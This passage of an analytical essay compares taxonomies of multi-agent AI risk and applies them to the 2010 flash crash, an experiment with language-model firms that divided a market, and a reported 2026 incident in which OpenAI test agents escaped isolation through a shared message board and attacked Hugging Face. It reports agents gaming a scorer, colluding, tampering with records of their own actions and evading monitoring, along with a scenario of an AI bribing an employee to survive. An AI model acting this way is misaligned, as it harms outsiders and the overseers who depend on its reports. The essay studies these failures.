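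The relation to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* is looser. Hammond and colleagues say that earlier cooperative AI agendas focused on the abilities agents need, while theirs focuses on how failures occur and also includes unwanted cooperation. This slightly overstates the difference, since Dafoe and colleagues had already discussed price-fixing and other cooperation against outsiders. The division by objectives resembles the 2020 paper's scale from common interest to pure conflict, but game theorists had long used the same division, so the resemblance alone doesn't prove that Hammond and colleagues borrowed it from that paper.

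Hammond and colleagues draw on *ARCHES* most clearly for the claim that aligning AI agents with different people doesn't prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge, a claim they also credit to Dafoe and others. They describe *ARCHES* and *TASRA* as framing catastrophic risk in terms of delegation and the responsibilities of those who delegate. They call the stories in these works illuminating, but aim for more concrete examples "at a more modest scale". They also cite *TASRA* on an eventual loss of control.

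None of the four kinds of delegation remains a category. The case of a single principal with several agents appears as the most likely source of miscoordination. The case of several principals sharing one agent is discussed under ethics as a partial way to avoid conflict, because sharing an agent replaces the problem of cooperation with that of respecting everyone's preferences. Risks that would arise in much the same way with a single AI system, including misalignment, are outside the scope.

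One heading under ethics, "Accountability Diffusion", resembles *TASRA*'s "diffusion of responsibility". The passage below it cites research on the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to act when others are present, but doesn't mention Critch and Russell. *TASRA*'s concern is with the people behind a technology, whereas Hammond and colleagues ask how to divide credit and blame among AI systems that act together.

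Their discussion of liability comes closer to Critch and Russell's concern. If neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended a harm or could reasonably have expected it, perhaps nobody is liable. If several agents contributed, a court must also decide how to divide responsibility among the people behind them. Joint and several liability, which lets an injured person claim the whole sum from any one of those responsible, might help with the division. It doesn't help when nobody is legally responsible, which is the first case in *TASRA*'s tree.

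### How the MIT repository sorts causes

*The AI risk repository* also includes accountability, in an altered form. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland build it by searching for existing classifications, extracting the risks in them, and sorting those risks both by cause and by type of harm. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

The compilers used software to find relevant papers among thousands, and they could not stop screening until it had found four key papers, including *TASRA*. They also cite *TASRA* as an example of a classification by cause, but they based their own causal scheme on Yampolskiy's matrix, which Critch and Russell had criticised as incomplete. The compilers chose the matrix partly because Yampolskiy's paper was among the most cited in their collection. It had 138 citations in November 2025, while *TASRA* was not among the twenty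 most cited documents, the last of which had 122.

The causal scheme asks three questions. The shares below are the compilers' own figures.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| **Entity:** whose decision or action causes the risk? | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| **Intent:** is it an expected outcome of pursuing a goal? | Yes 35%, no 35%, other 30% |
| **Timing:** does it occur before or after deployment? | Before 13%, after 62%, other 25% |

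These shares reflect how often the documents discuss each risk, so a risk that appears in twenty documents is counted twenty times. They do not measure how often a harm happens or how severe it is.

The timing question comes directly from Yampolskiy. The entity and intent questions divide up his four causes. Roughly, "on purpose" becomes a human cause with intent, "by mistake" a human cause without it, and "independently" an AI cause. The option "other" covers cases that fit neither main answer, so it closes the gap Critch and Russell found, but only as a catch-all. Type 1 in *TASRA* partly serves the same purpose.

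The repository's compilers coded the risks in *TASRA* as having human or AI causes. They coded none as "other", the option for unclear causes and for interactions between people and AI. But *TASRA* has a separate type for harm without a unified group behind it. The coding loses this distinction because it records whether a cause is human but not whether the humans form a group, so a thousand scattered developers and one well-organised laboratory receive the same code.

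In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell ask first whether the creators expect a substantial risk and then whether they intend harm. The repository's intent question also merges these two, because it counts an outcome as intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal. Read literally, this definition puts X-corp, which foresees harm to its users and carries on for profit, in the same class as a terrorist.

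Multi-agent risks are the last of 24 types of harm in the repository's other taxonomy and were probably added later. The Paris Peace Forum's *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025) describes a version with 43 documents and only 23 types, and the project's own site, the MIT AI Risk Repository, lists a report update from April 2025, two months after Hammond and colleagues published. The entry's wording also suggests a later addition. It describes incentives that can lead to conflict or collusion, cascading failures, selection pressures, security vulnerabilities, and a lack of shared information and trust. Almost all of these match one of Hammond and colleagues' categories, although the entry omits miscoordination.

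Critch and Krueger treated the number of agents as a property of every situation, so any danger could have a single-agent and a multi-agent form. The repository instead treats multi-agent risks as one type of harm among others, such as environmental damage and competition between developers. Its compilers accept that many risks belong to several types, but they file each under the most relevant one. The production web, for example, could go under multi-agent risks, competition, loss of human autonomy or the devaluation of human work, but would appear under only one.

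The December 2025 version of the MIT AI Risk Repository added nine classifications and about 200 risk categories, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). Multi-agent risks appear in only 7 per cent of the documents, or about five of the 74. This supports the complaint that most classifications still consider AI systems one at a time, but it overstates the neglect, because the compilers excluded documents devoted to a single category of risk. That rule could keep out specialised work on multi-agent risks.

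### Critch's second tree

In September 2025 Critch published another exhaustive classification, this time with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to *omnicide*, the killing of all or almost all humans. The categories depend on whether the killing was intended and, if so, whether the intent was that of states, institutions, individuals or an AI system. A case that fits several categories goes into the first one it matches.

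| Whose intent to kill? (2025) | Nearest types in *TASRA* (2023) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | Types 1 to 4 |
| A state's | Type 6: state weaponization |
| An institution's, such as a company's | Type 5: criminal weaponization |
| One or a few individuals' | Type 5: criminal weaponization |
| An AI system's | No type of its own |

The match is only approximate, because *TASRA* deals with a technology's creators, while the 2025 tree covers whoever meant to kill. The order of the questions also differs. *TASRA* starts with whether a unified group is accountable and reaches intent at the fourth question. The 2025 tree starts with intent, so it puts scattered, mistaken and indifferent creators in one category.

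Critch and Tsimerman summarise *TASRA* as a taxonomy based on whether there is intent to cause harm. They add that it doesn't classify risks by whether humans are involved or how many, and that it doesn't explicitly address omnicide. This summary understates what *TASRA* covers. Its first question, whether the creators form a unified group, is partly about the number of people involved, and the worst version of its production web scenario ends in human extinction.

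Their story of unintentional omnicide resembles the production web, but it deals differently with the objection that people without jobs would still own the companies and pass the laws. Robots gain legal rights and the vote, and some countries ban owning intelligent machines as a form of slavery. Humans become a minority of consumers and voters. Machines then cover farmland with solar panels, and most of the remaining people starve. This answers the objection, but it adds the assumption that people would grant full political rights to a population that could soon outnumber them.

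The same story shows how hard it can be to decide whether an omnicide is intentional. In it, some people protest violently, and the machines kill them "as pests". Critch and Tsimerman treat an omnicide as intentional if it grew out of an intent to kill even part of the population, which they compare to the legal doctrine of transferred intent. Their example therefore counts as unintentional only if the killings of protesters are incidental to the starvation.

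The rule has a larger effect on wars. In the story about states, automation makes countries less dependent on trade, and they hand the defence of their borders to millions of drones. Leaders who want to look tough program the drones with increasingly strict red lines. One violation sets off a counterattack that crosses another line, and the fighting spreads until it kills almost everyone. The leaders want to reverse the process but find it difficult and fear looking weak.

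This story counts as intentional omnicide because the drones' attacks were meant to kill someone, even though nobody in it wants humanity to die. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's concept of structure describes it better, since the danger comes from automated responses and competing governments, much as in their example of the railways in 1914. Hammond and colleagues would call it conflict. Someone who relied on the word "intentional" might look for a murderous government when limits on automated retaliation would do more good.

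The story about institutions has a similar cause. A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine to bargain with, but the bargaining fails. The 2020 tree left out weapons that people develop with AI's help. The 2025 tree includes them and classifies such a case by who meant to kill with the weapon. In the third story, a small group of terrorists rehearses its attack in a simulated world until the plan works.

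The category for AI systems departs further from Critch's earlier work. He and Krueger had preferred the term "delegation" partly because it doesn't assume that machines have desires. In the new story, a social media system trained to imitate people acquires a wish to survive, bribes and intimidates an employee into giving it the code of a more general system, and takes over the internet with that system's help. The new label draws attention to the machine's motives. *TASRA* would classify the same events by what the creators had expected, probably as worse than expected, which shifts attention to the developers' judgement.

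*TASRA* discussed some remedies under each type of risk, but Critch and Tsimerman offer none. They explain that any way of preventing omnicide requires somebody to hold the power to prevent it, and that they did not want to argue about who should. Their stories achieve the aim of answering people who hear warnings of extinction and ask "But how?" The stories are less useful for deciding which precaution to take first, because the taxonomy assigns no probabilities.

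Tsimerman and Critch have continued to collaborate. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, a non-profit with himself as scientific director and Critch as executive director. The institute aims to develop mathematical foundations for the safety of powerful AI, on the premise that nobody yet rigorously understands what safety would mean, "even in theory". This aim is closer to the research programme of *ARCHES* than to either of Critch's later trees.

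### The vocabulary in 2026

The repository's March 2026 version uses Hammond and colleagues' wording for its entry on multi-agent risks and cites them on the prospect of AI systems interacting autonomously. The topics in the Cooperative AI Foundation's June 2026 call for proposals also match three of the seven risk factors: commitment, network effects and emergent agency. The call is weaker evidence of adoption than the repository, because the foundation itself published the 2025 classification.

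The same call concerns agents that different parties deploy, which Critch and Krueger called the multi/multi situation, but it doesn't use their label. Neither of the two classifications from 2025 sorts anything by the four kinds of delegation, even though Critch co-wrote one of them.

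## Three cases sorted by each framework

The dry well and Dana's assistants fit the frameworks neatly because they are invented. Three documented cases are a harder test: a stock-market crash, an experiment with simulated firms, and a cyberattack by AI agents during a test. None threatened human survival, so Critch and Krueger's decision tree applies only by analogy, taking "prepotent" to mean "able to do serious damage before people could stop it" and "misaligned" to mean "harmful".

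### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Investors in American markets were nervous all that day because of economic news from Europe. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If panic among other traders doubled the volume, the program would also double its rate of sale.

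This account comes from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the two American market regulators. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within seconds, and arbitrageurs, who spread the fall to the stock market by buying the futures and selling the matching shares. By 2.45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

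An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, their price steadied and began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling, partly because small investors had left standing orders to sell if prices dropped. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2.40. By 3.08, 36 minutes after the sale began, most prices were back to normal.

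Kirilenko and colleagues examined E-mini transactions account by account for that day and the three days before. The high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the earlier days, but the slower market makers did not. Together, these intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a commissioner at one of the two regulators, summed up the official report with the words "there was no one culprit".

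Critch and Krueger blamed the trading programs of competing firms. Their account fairly describes how the fall spread, but it omits the single large order that set it off.

### Two programs divide a market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put language models in charge of two simulated firms that sell the same goods. In each round, both firms decide how much of each good to produce, and the price falls as their combined output rises. Economists call this *Cournot competition*. The team set out to replicate a 2024 experiment in which Lin and colleagues found that such firms learn to divide the market between them, even though nobody tells them to and they can't send each other messages.

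A hypothetical example shows why they might. Suppose two goods cost nothing to make, and the price of each is 12 minus the number of units of it produced. If the firms compete in both goods, each makes 4 units of each good, the price is 4, and each firm earns 32. If each firm makes only one good and produces 6 units of it, the price is 6 and each firm earns 36. Buyers then pay 50% more per unit and get 12 units in total instead of 16.

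The arrangement is fragile in a single round because a firm that also made 3 units of the other's good would earn 45 and leave its rival with 18. These payoffs rank in the same order as those of the two sprinkler controllers, and repeated rounds can sustain cooperation because a cheated firm can retaliate. Here, however, the public is better off if cooperation breaks down.

The team compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs under each. Three of the six pairings used the same model for both firms, and the other three used different models. The team mainly measured how far each firm specialised and how concentrated the market became, which it also converted into a scale of collusion.

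| Rules | Average collusion tier | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| **None beyond the market itself** | 3.1 | 50% |
| **A written ban on collusion in the prompt** | No reliable improvement | No reliable improvement |
| **Public rules with automatic penalties** | 1.8 | 5.6% |

Under the last set of rules, a separate program checked the market's results for signs of collusion and imposed penalties from a published list. It didn't alter the firms' decisions directly. The number of runs with severe collusion fell from 45 to 5.

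The result is large, but the team was testing its own proposal in an artificial market with two sellers. Its measures can also show that a market was divided, but not why. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that some apparent collusion between learning programs comes from the programs exploring their alternatives imperfectly, though buyers would pay the higher price whatever the cause.

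### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, gave each its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later investigated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a shared place to leave messages and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

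Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. They wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. Most already had an answer that the scorer would have accepted, but they held back because they wrongly believed it would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that all this effort did not improve their scores.

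The agents divided the work and assigned tasks to one another. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could help the others. Agents sometimes overwrote each other's work, and a few refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical.

No person ordered the attack, but OpenAI chose the test, launched the agents, and ran them without the monitoring it used for many other internal activities. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

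METR's report has limits that affect how to classify the case. OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, and the seven questions it agreed on with METR didn't cover the company's own response. The researchers had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Copies of that model had joined the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it misled them.

### The results side by side

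| Framework | Flash crash | Market experiment | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kinds of delegation (2020)** | Multi/multi | Multi/multi | Single/multi |
| **Critch and Krueger's tree, by analogy (2020)** | Uncoordinated development | Uncoordinated development, if the firms use different models | Unrecognised prepotence, though involuntary deployment describes it better |
| **Causes of conflict (2020)** | Private information, at a stretch | None, because the firms cooperated | None, because nobody tried to bargain |
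| **Cooperative capabilities (2020)** | Institutions were too weak | The firms could cooperate, but no institution protected buyers | The agents had all four to some degree and used them against outsiders |
| ***TASRA*'s types (2023)** | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Type 1, if the firms use different models | Type 3: worse than expected, with a case for Types 2 and 4 |
| **Failure modes (2025)** | None clearly | Collusion | Collusion |

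Private information is a doubtful classification for the crash. Only the fund knew how much it still had to sell, and it had a reason to hide this, since announcing it might have led others to sell first. This resembles the secrecy in Fearon's account, but his account explains why bargaining fails, and in the crash nobody made a demand that somebody else rejected.

The crash also fits poorly into the failure modes of Hammond and colleagues. It would count as a conflict only if another outcome would have been better for someone and worse for nobody. Anyone who bought a share at 60 per cent below its earlier price, and was allowed to keep it, would have done worse on a calm afternoon, so on a strict reading the crash was not a conflict. One could argue that it was, because every trader would have preferred a calm market before knowing who would be lucky. One of the seven risk factors, destabilising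 dynamics, clearly fits, because the fund's program sold faster as others traded more.

For the market experiment, two of the labels depend on which models the firms use, even though the harm to buyers is the same. If the firms use models from different developers, no unified group created the combination that raised prices. If both use the same model, as in half of the pairings, a single developer made the technology, and the case moves further down both trees. Classifying it then requires deciding whether the developer should have foreseen how its model would behave when paired with a copy of itself.

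The four cooperative capabilities are easiest to recognise in the attack. The agents understood terse messages almost immediately, and they had a channel for communication. They pressed one another to keep promises, and some began to sign messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. They developed simple institutions, such as the right to put a shared tool on hold or veto a plan, but these worked unevenly. For example, one agent announced a risky step and gave the others only about 40 seconds to object.

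### Were 1,200 copies one system?

The agents count as many systems under Critch and Krueger's bandwidth test, because far more information passed within each agent than between them. The agents posted an average of about 58 messages and files each over roughly five days, and some of the files were large. But a single agent's own record of its work often ran to many millions of *tokens*, the fragments of text that a language model processes.

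The agents' behaviour supports the same answer. They had different tasks, disagreed about tactics, and needed signatures to know who was speaking, none of which would be useful to a single system.

However, treating the agents' choices as hundreds of independent decisions would be a mistake. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it. METR also suggests that the agents may have understood one another so easily because they were copies of the same or similar models.

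The count affects two other entries in the table. If the copies were one system, the delegation was single/single, and collusion is impossible because it takes at least two parties. The count also affects the remedy. Treating the agents as one system makes sense for retraining, since retraining one model would change the behaviour of most of them at once, but treating them as many is better for monitoring, since no single agent's record contained the whole operation. OpenAI's response includes both approaches. It is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents, and it now requires every model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above to have its reasoning monitored during training and tests that involve tools.

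### Was OpenAI one stakeholder?

OpenAI counts as one stakeholder under Critch and Krueger's rule for institutions. Each agent received a task and clear rules for how it could complete it, and there is no sign that departments gave conflicting orders.

Within the company, one team had seen the message board in May, but the people responsible for the response in July didn't understand its significance. This difference in knowledge doesn't change the delegation label, because it didn't affect what the agents were told to do. It matters a lot in *TASRA*, where the type depends on what "the creators" expected, because a company can be a single stakeholder and still have no single expectation.

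The label "single/multi" also hides an important change during the incident, when agents began taking assignments from other agents. The label covers only the work humans hand to machines, so it stays the same no matter how much work one machine assigns to another. METR notes that the agents may have treated these assignments as instructions. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which it had taught models to work together.

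### What did the creators expect?

*TASRA* covers harm to a whole society, so its tree applies to a breach of one company only by analogy. Even then, the breach could plausibly fit any of three types.

The case is Type 2 if OpenAI didn't expect the technology to have a major impact. One argument for this is that the model behind most of the attack was for internal research and the company never intended to release it. The argument is weak, because OpenAI plainly expects its models in general to change society, and it was testing this one for dangerous skills.

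The choice between Types 3 and 4 is harder. OpenAI says it runs such tests to find out what its models can do and which safeguards they need before release, so it must have thought the models might be dangerous in the wrong hands. If that counts as expecting a substantial risk, the case is Type 4, willful indifference, because there was no intent to harm. If the company must have expected the test itself to be dangerous, which it seems not to have, the case is Type 3.

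Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". These early warnings point to Type 4 if somebody understood and ignored them, and to Type 3 if nobody understood them. Type 3 fits the published evidence better, because the leaders who could have stopped the tests apparently didn't know what their colleagues had seen. However, that evidence comes from OpenAI, and METR's investigation did not check it.

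The older tree has a different difficulty, which is the order of its questions. Whether the team failed to recognise how powerful the technology was comes before whether the deployment was permitted. OpenAI knew that its model was highly capable, but it says that the agents, by pooling their work, may have achieved well beyond what any one of them could. If the team overlooked that combined ability, the case is classed as unrecognised prepotence, even though involuntary deployment is the more natural description of a research model that acts on the outside world without its developers' permission.

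### Who could act on the answers?

The delegation labels are most useful for showing who must agree to a remedy. OpenAI could change its tests on its own authority, and it did. Apart from the fund, no trading firm could have made the market safe on 6 May by changing its own program. Another large seller could have caused the same trouble on another day, so preventing it required an exchange or a regulator. But the labels leave out Hugging Face and the buyers in the simulated market, because neither had delegated anything.

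The attack was a failure of single/multi control, a gap in the research of 2020 and the one box that Critch and Krueger left empty. A few days before the attack, OpenAI wiped an earlier message board when it repaired the service that the agents were misusing. The agents built another within about a day of the tests restarting.

Critch and Krueger's tree is meant for developers, who can match the type of mistake to a line of research. But it allows only one label per case, which is a weakness here. OpenAI blames the attack on a mixture of cheating, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents that adopted one another's goals. It also says that its monitoring and its response to warnings were inadequate. Someone who worked only on the problem identified by the tree's first "yes" would neglect most of these.

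Clifton's causes of conflict add almost nothing to the analysis of these three cases, partly because the cases selected don't include a failed negotiation. If two states' AI systems had failed to agree on a border, his scheme would have been the most helpful of the six. But it explains why parties fail to cooperate, which was not the problem in the experiment or the attack.

The list of cooperative capabilities helps people who design markets and other shared systems, provided they ask who benefits from the cooperation. In the crash, no rule required anyone to keep buying E-minis, and a five-second halt was enough to steady their price. The experiment provides the clearest evidence about institutions, because a written ban had no reliable effect, while enforced rules reduced severe collusion by almost 90%. Making the simulated firms better at communicating or committing to agreements would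 probably have left buyers worse off.

*TASRA* is more useful to courts and legislators, who need to know whether to treat a developer as mistaken, negligent or malicious. Unlike outsiders, they can demand internal documents and question witnesses. An engineer trying to prevent the next attack gains little from learning whether the last one was Type 3 or Type 4, because better isolation and monitoring would help in both cases.

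Whoever monitors the agents can use the failure modes of Hammond and colleagues, since the evidence for them is mostly in the agents' behaviour. But "collusion" covers both the firms and the hackers, even though a competition authority would have to deal with two firms that divided a market, while OpenAI could stop its own agents. The failure modes are more informative when combined with the delegation labels, because multi/multi collusion needs a public rule, while the owner can handle single/multi collusion.

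### Would two people choose the same labels?

Careful readers would probably agree that the crash was multi/multi and that the simulated firms colluded, at least in the sense that they divided the market. Those judgements depend mainly on who used which systems and what the systems did. Readers are much more likely to disagree about which *TASRA* type fits the attack, because that depends on what people inside a company expected.

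Researchers can measure this kind of agreement by giving the same cases to several people who don't consult one another. A common measure, *Cohen's kappa*, corrects for matches expected by chance. Suppose two readers choose the same label for 70 per cent of cases, and would agree on 40 per cent by chance, given how often each uses each label. Their kappa is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.5, so they achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

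METR's investigation shows how much a definition can matter, even for a yes-or-no question. Its researchers used AI classifiers to estimate what share of agents were interested in tampering with the records of their own actions. Under a narrow definition, the estimate was at least 20 per cent. Some earlier estimates were around 50 per cent, but they used looser criteria and included other ways of interfering with the scorer.

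Classifications of recorded events are easier to test in this way than classifications of responsibility. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe one such classification, MAST (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), which has fourteen failure modes and more than 1,600 annotated records of AI agents at work. Two annotators can read the same record and compare their labels. To test *TASRA* this way, researchers would first have to find out, for each case, what the AI system's creators knew and when, and for most incidents only the company involved could supply that information.
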